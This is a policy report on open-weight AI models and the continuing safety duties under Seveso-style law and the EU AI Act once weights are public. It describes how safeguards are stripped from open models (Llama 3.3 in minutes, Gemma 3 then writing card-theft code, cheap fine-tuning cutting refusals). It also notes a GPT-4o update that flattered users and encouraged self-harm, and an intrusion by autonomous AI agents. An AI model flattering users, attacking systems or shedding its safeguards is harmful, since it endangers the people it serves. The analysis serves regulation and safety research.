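# Open-weight AI models and safety duties when no operator controls the copies

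## What is an open-weight release, and why does safety regulation look for an operator?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model without asking its developer. Laws on dangerous industrial activity usually place continuing duties, such as monitoring, repair and accident reporting, on an operator, meaning the party that runs or controls the hazard. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it is no longer obvious who the operator is. This problem extends to recent, capable models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to the capability index of the research group Epoch AI.

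### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

To run a language model, a computer loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers and combines those numbers with the weights in many layers of arithmetic. The result is a probability for each possible next word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights: the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the right continuation more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less. A fine-tuned model is called a derivative, as are compressed copies and mergers of several models. The refusals that a developer trains into a model are also stored in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals.

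*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels, in order of increasing openness, are access through an app, access through an API (a channel for sending requests to the developer's service), and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. Customers don't get the weights at any of these levels. In an open-weight release, the developer offers the weights for download. Some releases also include the training code and data, with or without restrictions on use.

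People often use "open source" loosely for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reserves the term for systems that give outsiders what they need to use, study, share and modify them, and weights alone do not meet that standard. Half of the ten most used open models carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but even these may fail its definition of open source AI because their developers keep the data or code private. The distinction matters less for safety duties than for research, since the weights are enough to run and change the model.

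### One release, from upload to a stranger's machine

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, developed the language model GLM-5.2. According to NVIDIA's software catalogue, one version appeared on Hugging Face, the main public host for such models, on 16 June 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reports having 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. The developer's download page, *GLM-5*, also links to a second host, ModelScope. Zhipu (2026) attached the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not require anyone to report back.

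GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion weights, which fill about 1.37 terabytes in their original format. That is too much for most machines, so other parties soon compressed them. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits and loses some accuracy. NVIDIA (2026), the chip maker, uploaded a quantized copy on 25 June, nine days after the date in its catalogue. Lorbus's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* is a community-built version of about 459 gigabytes, small enough for a single server with eight graphics processors. Unsloth, an account that specialises in such conversions, compressed the model much further and ran it on one desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, at more than 20 word fragments a second. Unsloth's accompanying comparison with two closed models used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how much ability the model kept after compression.

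All of these parties are modifiers, and each also became a source for further copies. In *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, harmya-modal compressed only part of the network, and the page's family tree lists 141 quantized versions of the same parent model. Some re-uploads modify versions that were already modified. One individual altered the model further and left NVIDIA's description in place, and another account's re-upload carries the same text, so visitors to either page read NVIDIA's description of a file someone else uploaded.

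In July 2026 Hugging Face, the host, also became a user. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by autonomous AI agents that left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze the log. It chose the original model rather than a derivative, so the chain from developer to user was short. Even so, Zhipu, the developer, had no part in the work. None of the attack data went to its servers, and it could not approve or refuse the use.

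### What Seveso III asks of an operator

The European Union's law on major industrial accidents, known as Seveso III, assumes that somebody is in charge of each site it regulates. *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above certain quantities, with heavier duties for "upper-tier" sites, which hold the most. It defines an operator as any person or company that operates or controls such a site or, where national law provides for it, has been delegated decisive economic or technical power over it. It defines the site as "the whole location under the control of an operator". Because the two definitions depend on each other, a place that nobody controls has no operator to regulate and, on a strict reading, is not a site either.

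Before it opens, a company that plans to store chlorine in upper-tier quantities sends the national authority a notification with the address, the name of the person in charge, and the kind and amount of substance on the premises. It also writes a major-accident prevention policy and a safety report, and reviews both at least every five years. The safety report has to identify how a major accident could happen and show that the company has taken the necessary measures against one. The company also reviews this report after any major accident and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

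Before the company significantly enlarges its stock or changes a process in a way that could affect the danger, it reviews all these documents and informs the authority. JRC (2017), the European Commission's research centre, explains that change is managed this way because an operator can increase the risk without meaning to. The centre applies the principle to the whole life of a site, including decommissioning. The European Union's directive also has an annex on safety management that calls for procedures on maintenance, ageing equipment and reporting near misses.

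The company keeps an internal emergency plan, tests it at least every three years and activates it immediately when an accident begins. Afterwards it must tell the authority what happened, which substances were involved and how it will prevent a repeat. Inspectors normally visit an upper-tier site at least once a year, and the company must be able to prove to them at any time that it has taken all the measures the directive requires. If its measures are seriously deficient, the state must prohibit the use of the site or the part concerned.

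The directive applies more or less only within the site. Other rules cover transport by road, rail or pipeline outside it. Even for chlorine, then, these duties apply only while the substance is in a place that somebody controls.

### Four powers, and what publication does to them

An operator can carry out these duties only if it can observe the hazard, change it, stop it and decide who has access to it. The directive never lists these four powers, but its requirements imply them. Control over access is the least explicit, because the directive says little about gates or locks and presupposes that one party controls the location.

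| Power | Seveso III duties that depend on it | Who holds it once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Declare the inventory, monitor performance, report accidents and near misses | Each holder, for its own copies |
| Change | Maintain equipment, correct faults, review modifications in advance | Each holder, for its own copies |
| Stop | Carry out the emergency plan, obey a prohibition on use | Each holder for its own copies; a host for the downloads it offers |
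| Decide who has access | Keep the location under control, train staff and subcontractors | Every holder, since each can pass copies on |

A company that runs a closed model is in much the same position as the chlorine company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to go back to the previous version because the model ran on a service it controlled. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies already released or make anyone switch to the new one.

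Zhipu has acknowledged the difference in a risk framework for models like its own, which it produced with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that many existing safety protocols assume a developer who can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. Zhipu gives up these three of the four powers each time it publishes a model.

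After publication, the hazard lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy, and no single party holds the four powers over all the copies. Everyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gains complete control of one copy. A firm that runs it in its own data centre could meet a good part of a Seveso-style list for that copy. It could keep logs, test changes before making them and switch the model off. But a regulator can enforce such duties only against the holders it can find, and there is no register of holders.

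Nobody knows how many copies exist. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and explains why download counts are a poor guide. A company may download a model once and serve it to any number of people from its own machines, while automated software tests may download the same file repeatedly. Derivatives are also hard to count. Alibaba says its Qwen models have more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 on its platform, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. The figures may differ because some derivatives are hosted elsewhere or because the counting methods differ, and neither figure can include derivatives that their makers kept private.

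Users also don't always get the model from its first developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on the same platform, includes the family tree of an IBM model with 146 derivatives, many of them from independent contributors. Lambert and Brand identified parent models through a tag on each model's page, so their count would miss any derivative without the tag.

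The comparison with a chemical plant is imperfect. Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and most people who run them are doing ordinary work, so in that respect a model is less dangerous to keep than a tank of chlorine. But it is much harder to contain, because someone who passes on a copy keeps the original, and the new holder can use the model in all the same ways.

### Why many people want the weights public

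A government could try to avoid the problem by forbidding release. The objection is that a ban would also remove much of what people value in open weights, because those benefits come from the same loss of central control.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a good example. Its team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. Its explanation is still plausible, and running a model locally has similar benefits for anyone with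 confidential records or no reliable internet connection. If Zhipu, the model's developer, had kept the power to observe and refuse uses, the team would have lost part of this advantage.

Some research on how models work internally also requires direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Outsiders can use the weights to check a developer's statements about its model, but the Open Source Initiative points out that without the data and code, they may be unable to fully audit or repair it.

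Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, and published weights let people who could never pay that adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Tse and colleagues add that open release lowers barriers to entry and spreads influence over AI beyond a few rich firms and countries. But it spreads that influence unevenly. According to figures cited by the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so many independent users inherit the choices and flaws of a few developers. Open models also handle 20% of usage by volume of text but earn only 4% of the revenue. That is good for users, but it means some developers would have little income from a release to pay for years of safety work on it.

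A ban in Europe or the United States alone would also leave most of the current supply in place. Lambert and Brand found that models from Chinese developers were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026.

None of this makes every release a good idea. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models at or near the frontier in risky domains, to avoid burdening the rest. For the models the framework covers, the debate is often about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk is a reasonable test for a single release, though hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues add that several releases can each pass this test and still add up to a large increase in risk.

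## What can a developer still do once the weights are public?

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of other people's copies but keeps some influence over the model. It can take down its own download page, publish a corrected version, warn users and keep running the model as a service. Most of its remaining influence is over how easily new people can get and run the model.

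### Two closed models that their developers could stop

In less than a week, OpenAI launched, monitored and withdrew an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Tests and a small user trial before launch had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the service adds to each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

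OpenAI used its powers as an operator to observe the fault, change the model's instructions and stop the faulty version, without needing users to do anything. Observing the fault mattered most, because no test before launch had caught it.

Anthropic's shut-off in June 2026 was more drastic. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told it that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shut-off the same day.

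Anthropic could also restore access in stages. It first restored Mythos 5 to a select group of government-approved organisations. The public got Fable 5 back 18 days after losing it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

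Anthropic objected to the government's order, saying the evidence concerned a narrow way around its safeguards, which had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order took the best models away from defenders. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shut-off and cited the shut-off as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models. For those customers, a developer's power to stop a model is a reason to avoid that model. A similar order to Zhipu could have closed its service and download pages, but anyone who already had the weights could have kept using them.

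### Microsoft's attempt to take back WizardLM-2

Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, soon after its researchers released it on Monday 15 April 2024. The company required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release, according to a report by The Information that appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The researchers had skipped toxicity testing, a required check for whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. They apologised the next day in a post that Android Authority reproduces, explaining that they had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure.

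Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 8x22B from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. By then several people had downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to both platforms, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI, which had no part in making the model, was already running it for customers when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI later published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, which reported on the test that Microsoft had missed.

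One of the re-uploads, an unrelated user's Hugging Face page called *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still available in July 2026 and had recorded 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The page lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows copying and redistribution and does not let the licensor revoke that permission at will. Microsoft had therefore given up much of its legal control over access as well as its practical control.

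Microsoft's withdrawal of the model is a limited test of whether a developer can recall public weights. The company withdrew it over a missed procedure, and nobody had shown that it was dangerous, so people had little reason to hesitate before re-uploading it. A determined effort to remove every public copy of a plainly dangerous model might get further, but it would still miss the copies on private machines.

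Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o but could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

### Why a correction does not replace the old copies

A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot update the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies are files on other people's disks, with no built-in connection to the developer. Each holder has to hear about the correction, download it and decide to use it. A company that has tested its product on the old version may have good reason to delay, since the new version could behave differently and break the product.

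Derivatives further slow the adoption of corrected weights. Anyone who has fine-tuned or compressed the old weights has to repeat the work on the new ones, and their users then have to switch as well. For a model with as many derivatives as GLM-5.2, a fix would depend on many separate decisions by people who have no contract with Zhipu. Someone who wants to misuse the model has an incentive to keep the flawed version.

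An old copy also keeps the same weaknesses. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the non-profit FAR.AI points out that once somebody finds and shares a way around an open-weight model's safeguards, that method can keep working indefinitely. The provider of a closed model can respond to each discovery, which makes a shared method less useful over time.

The developer also can't issue a new system prompt, which was OpenAI's quickest remedy, because whoever runs a copy writes its system prompt. A developer can publish external filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out, alongside the weights. But the model works without them, so they protect only when the person running it chooses to use them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes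 filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products. Most companies want their products to behave well and so have a reason to use filters, but filters don't stop a capable person who intends harm.

### How quickly the built-in safeguards came off

Each copy of a model keeps the refusals that its developer trained into it, but they are easy to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of well-known open models. Using a free tool, the newspaper removed the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered model then responded to requests that the original had refused. An altered version of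 Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card information.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards of the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and the 13 million counts downloads, not users. The newspaper's report also doesn't establish how accurate or useful most of the answers were. But the ten-minute result is consistent with other evidence. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that an international team could modify all 21 of the leading open-weight models it tested to bypass their safeguards.

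*Guardrails Under Test*, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published in July 2026, cites an experiment in which less than $200 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to roughly 1%. The article mainly discusses a benchmark in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Overall, the models refused fully in 57% of cases. The two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

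So the safeguards had some effect, though they were far from complete even before they were removed. Removing them can also make a model less capable, and the article notes that nobody has publicly established whether the newest and largest models resist removal. A developer has little reason to rely on such resistance unless it can establish it before release. Google likewise stressed its safety evaluations before launch in its reply to the Financial Times, and called the problem a known challenge for all open models. Researchers are also trying to design safeguards that survive modification, which would reduce the need to intervene later.

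### What a developer can see

Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a general way around Fable 5's safeguards, so it tried to make such methods hard to develop and relied on monitoring to catch and shut down any that succeeded. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, at some commercial cost, so that it could investigate. An open-weight developer can still make its safeguards as hard to defeat as possible, but it has no way to monitor copies on other people's machines or shut down the methods that work against them.

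In 2025, the US standards agency NIST studied the wider problem of monitoring deployed AI systems through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists the difficulty of capturing the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring large-scale impacts. It also quotes earlier research on transparency, which found that developers do not know how people use their model unless a deployer (a company that puts the model into service) monitors use or passes on its customers' reports.

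Deployers have several reasons to keep that information to themselves. Logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and they may have promised business customers privacy. Workshop participants added that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. These obstacles also affect closed models that other companies build into their products, but the developer of a closed model still runs it and receives every request. With an open-weight model, the deployer may be the only party with any logs, and a private individual does not have to keep any.

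A developer can still learn some things about how its model behaves after release. If an open-weight model flattered its users as much as the GPT-4o update did, many of them would probably complain in public, where the developer could read the complaints. Zhipu could learn of the investigation at Hugging Face because Hugging Face chose to write about it. But people who deliberately misuse a model have every reason to hide it, so a developer is likely to hear about ordinary faults much sooner than about the uses that most concern regulators.

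Keeping a model closed lets its developer monitor for misuse, but does not guarantee that the developer will notice it. Rao and colleagues note that Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio cannot definitively determine what a user intends, and workshop participants said that many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service.

### What still slows the spread

A developer has more influence over people who don't yet have a copy of the model than over those who do. If it removes its download page and the main platforms remove the re-uploads, the model becomes harder to find. Bengio and colleagues call this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute also advises that halting downloads can slow a model's spread. The developer can't do this alone, because each platform decides what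 to do about re-uploads by other users, and what the law should require of platforms is a separate question.

A model's size can also make it hard for individuals to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. They take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and the model can run on an eight-processor server of NVIDIA's B300 class, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide by the rental company Vast.ai. Few individuals own such a machine. Compression helps less than it did with GLM-5.2, because Moonshot published the weights in an already compact format. Even if K3 were compressed as heavily as the version of GLM-5.2 that Unsloth made for desktop computers, it would still need nearly a terabyte of memory.

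Hardware is a weaker obstacle than these figures suggest. Vast.ai's guide advertises the same class of hardware for rent on demand, so a user can pay for a few hours instead of buying a server. Storing a copy is also much easier than running one. K3's 1.4 terabytes take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so someone could save the model within a window like the one Microsoft left open for WizardLM-2 and find the hardware later. Only one party needs the hardware, because it can run the model for others. *Guardrails Under Test*, which calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", describes the possibility of a company in a permissive country running an altered frontier model as a service for anyone with an account.

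The same costs lead many people to use open models through a hosted service, and the developer often runs one. Moonshot offered K3 this way from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Until then it held all four powers over the model, and it still holds them over its own service. How well these powers protect people depends on how the developer uses them. British and American government evaluators tested the hosted version and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits. Moonshot has no such powers over customers of other hosts, just as Microsoft had none over OctoAI's customers.

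Old models also fall out of use, because people generally move to the newest and best ones. Download figures are consistent with this: the WizardLM-2 re-upload has 9,808 monthly downloads, while gpt-oss-120b has 3 million. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different dates and the re-upload is only one source of the model. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can speed up this shift by replacing a harmful model with a safer one.

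Releasing a better replacement model probably works well for ordinary users, and it may be the most effective correction an open-weight developer has. It works less well against misuse, because an old model that is good enough for a harmful task stays good enough after a better one appears. If someone with a harmful purpose does switch to the newer model, the replacement helps only if its dangerous abilities are weaker or its safeguards are harder to remove.

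### Which powers are lost

Once the weights are public, a developer loses any power that depends on the cooperation of the person holding a copy. It can no longer change or stop copies outside its own systems. It also can't observe them, although public complaints, research and voluntary reports give it a partial picture. Its control over access is only weakened, because it can still make the model harder to find without the consent of people who already have it, and hardware costs limit how many of them can run it. This control is strongest in the first hours after release, before many people have copies. Microsoft acted within hours of releasing WizardLM-2, but several people already had it.

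## Which duties in current AI law fail when nobody controls the copies?

Publishing a model's weights leaves most disclosure duties intact but weakens or ends most control duties. The developer can still describe its model, explain its tests and publish a safety policy using only its own records and copy. But it can't monitor, correct or shut down the model everywhere without control over other people's copies.

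The main laws on advanced AI models contain both kinds of duty. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed an explicit shutdown duty.

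In the table, a duty "becomes nominal" if it still applies but the developer can no longer carry it out for most copies. It "lapses" if the rule stops applying to published weights.

| Duty | Power it needs | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and summarise its training data (EU) | None over other people's copies | Survives, though the EU waives part of it for many open models |
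| Publish a safety framework or a report on the model (EU code, California, New York) | None over other people's copies | Survives |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities (EU) | None over other people's copies | Survives |
| Submit to yearly independent audits (Illinois) | None over other people's copies | Survives |
| Find and report serious incidents (EU, California, New York) | Observe | Becomes nominal for private copies |
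| Reduce risks that appear after release (EU) | Change | Becomes nominal |
| Withdraw the model from the market (EU) | Decide who has access | Survives for the developer's own downloads and service |
| Recall the model (EU) | Stop | Becomes nominal |
| Protect the weights from theft (EU code, California) | Decide who has access | Lapses |
| Be able to shut the model down (SB 1047, vetoed) | Stop | Would have lapsed for other people's copies |

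### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. An open-weight developer can do all of this without seeing anyone else's copy.

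The Act nevertheless waives the first two duties for open-source models. To qualify, the developer must license the model so that people can access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists an exemption from Article 54's requirement that developers outside the EU appoint a representative there.

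A downloadable model does not automatically qualify for reduced documentation duties. GLM-5.2's MIT licence gives all the necessary permissions, but many open-weight licences are more restrictive. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes licences that limit commercial use or forbid using the model to train a competitor. A developer that publishes weights under such a licence could still have to provide the full documentation.

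The waiver does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Recital 104*, in the Act's preamble, states that openness is not enough to exempt such a model from the rules.

The exemption relieves developers of paperwork they could easily do, on the theory that an open model is already fairly transparent. It therefore has little to do with loss of control. Once a model is capable enough to lose the exemption, its developer also takes on the duties in Article 55, several of which are hard to perform for copies that other people hold.

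### What Article 55 asks for after release

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives four additional duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the model's use. It must track and report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article makes no exception for open weights.

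The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these short provisions into detailed commitments. Developers can voluntarily sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

Developers can still meet evaluation duties after publishing a model, and publication can even make this easier. The code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and a public download is one accepted way to do this. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which a developer might not want to publish.

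The duty to reduce risk is harder to meet. Under the code, developers assess and reduce risk continuously "along the entire model lifecycle", with no end date for published weights. But most of the safeguards it lists either have to be in place before release, like trained refusals, or work only on a service that somebody runs, like usage monitoring. The code accounts for this by requiring safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also interpret the code as relying on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is difficult. If a new danger appears later, the developer can offer only updates and tools that people with copies can ignore.

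The security commitment is the only one that explicitly ends when a model's weights are published. Signatories protect the model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its weights or securely delete them. This is sensible, since there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download.

A related provision exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. When one developer publishes a strong model, the commitment may therefore stop applying to weaker models that other developers have kept closed. The exemption appears to be based on marginal risk, since stealing a weaker model adds little danger if a better one is publicly available. That reasoning is less convincing if the closed model has a dangerous ability that the open one lacks.

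The code also requires developers to update their risk reports if a model's abilities change materially, for instance through further training, or if people start using it in materially different ways. It is less clear how this applies to open weights, because the code does not specify whether a derivative fine-tuned by someone else counts as a change to the original model. If it does, the developer of a popular model could have a new reason to update its report almost every week, but only for derivatives it knows about.

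### Incident reports and the problem of finding out

Suppose someone fine-tunes a published model on a private computer and uses it to shut down part of a power grid. Police seize the computer four months later, and a newspaper names the model. The code gives the developer two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but the two days start only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a report sent four months after the attack could still meet the deadline.

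The same rule applies to the code's other deadlines: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. This is fair to the developer, which can't report an incident it doesn't know about. But a company that runs a closed model may discover an ongoing attack from its own logs.

The developer's report would also contain less. The developer could probably describe the harm and give approximate dates from public sources. But a full analysis of the cause should include the inputs that led to the harmful output, and these would be on the attacker's computer, if they still existed. The code lets developers report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what information they lack. It also says that evidence of an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before a developer hears of it.

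A signatory to the code must still look for incidents. It should consider methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. It must also review sources such as police and media reports, and tell modifiers and users how to report an incident. These methods suit open weights reasonably well because none requires access to a private machine.

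If the developer also runs its own service, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3, it must monitor the model there too. Tse and colleagues suggest using patterns of abuse on such a service as indirect evidence of what people do with downloaded copies, since the two may be similar. They also recommend monitoring publicly hosted derivatives and sharing warnings between companies. They accept that these measures leave most of the gap open, and say that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

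Incident reporting therefore combines the two kinds of duty. The reporting itself is disclosure, which remains possible when nobody controls the copies. Finding the incident depends on the power to observe, so the duty works best for harms that are public and traceable to a particular model. A fraud or failed attack that nobody traces to a model would never trigger the reporting deadline.

The EU has begun to let people other than the developer supply the missing information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on these models. For open-weight models, these channels may matter more than the developer's own reports, because a company that runs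 the model has the logs.

### What a recall could achieve

On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls recall the strongest measure in the AI Act. OpenAI runs its closed models itself, so it could comply with a recall by switching the model off.

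The law is worded more mildly than the spokesman's statement. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

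An open-weight developer could partly comply with such a request. To restrict or withdraw a model, it could close its own service and its download page, as Microsoft did with the page for WizardLM-2. The code also mentions changing the licence as a way to restrict a model, but a new licence would not cancel permissions already given under an irrevocable one. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

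The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. The definition covers systems, meaning working products, rather than models themselves, but it is the nearest guide to what recalling a model would mean. A developer cannot achieve any of these three outcomes for weights on other people's machines.

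The words "aiming to achieve" suggest that a provider might comply by making a serious attempt, such as publishing a warning, asking hosts to delete copies and urging companies to switch to another version. If a court accepted that reading, the provider could meet the duty even if most private copies stayed in use. If the court required an actual result, the provider could not comply, and a fine would punish the decision to publish but would not make the copies any safer.

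Binding commitments may be more useful in such a case, since the developer and the Commission could choose measures that are still possible. In their framework with Zhipu, Tse and colleagues similarly say that if a published model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the response has to move to the wider ecosystem because the release cannot be reversed.

### A newer rule that distinguishes by control

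An EU amendment from July 2026 deals with lost control more directly by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices such as this one.

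The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the ban prohibits providers from marketing a system intended to produce such material. If a system isn't intended to produce it but could foreseeably and repeatedly do so, the provider needs reasonable safeguards. For a provider that keeps "effective control", for instance through a website, those safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system. The preamble gives open-source release as an example.

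Tying continuing duties to control is more workable than imposing a uniform duty to monitor and correct, because it does not require open-weight developers to monitor and correct copies they cannot control. But it also lets a company reduce its duties by giving up control, even though doing so may increase the danger. The approach works only if the duties before release are strict enough to make up for the weaker ones afterwards.

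Under the preamble, safeguards should also take account of foreseeable ways to get around them "without significant technical modification". Changing a model's weights sounds like a significant modification, but it may not count as one when a free tool can do it in minutes, as the Financial Times found with Llama 3.3. If such tools count as foreseeable circumvention, training a model to refuse will rarely be enough for an open release. If they don't, a developer could satisfy the rule with safeguards it knows people will remove. It is also unclear when published weights, without an app around them, count as an AI system for the purposes of the ban.

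### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not this power. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. It also reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

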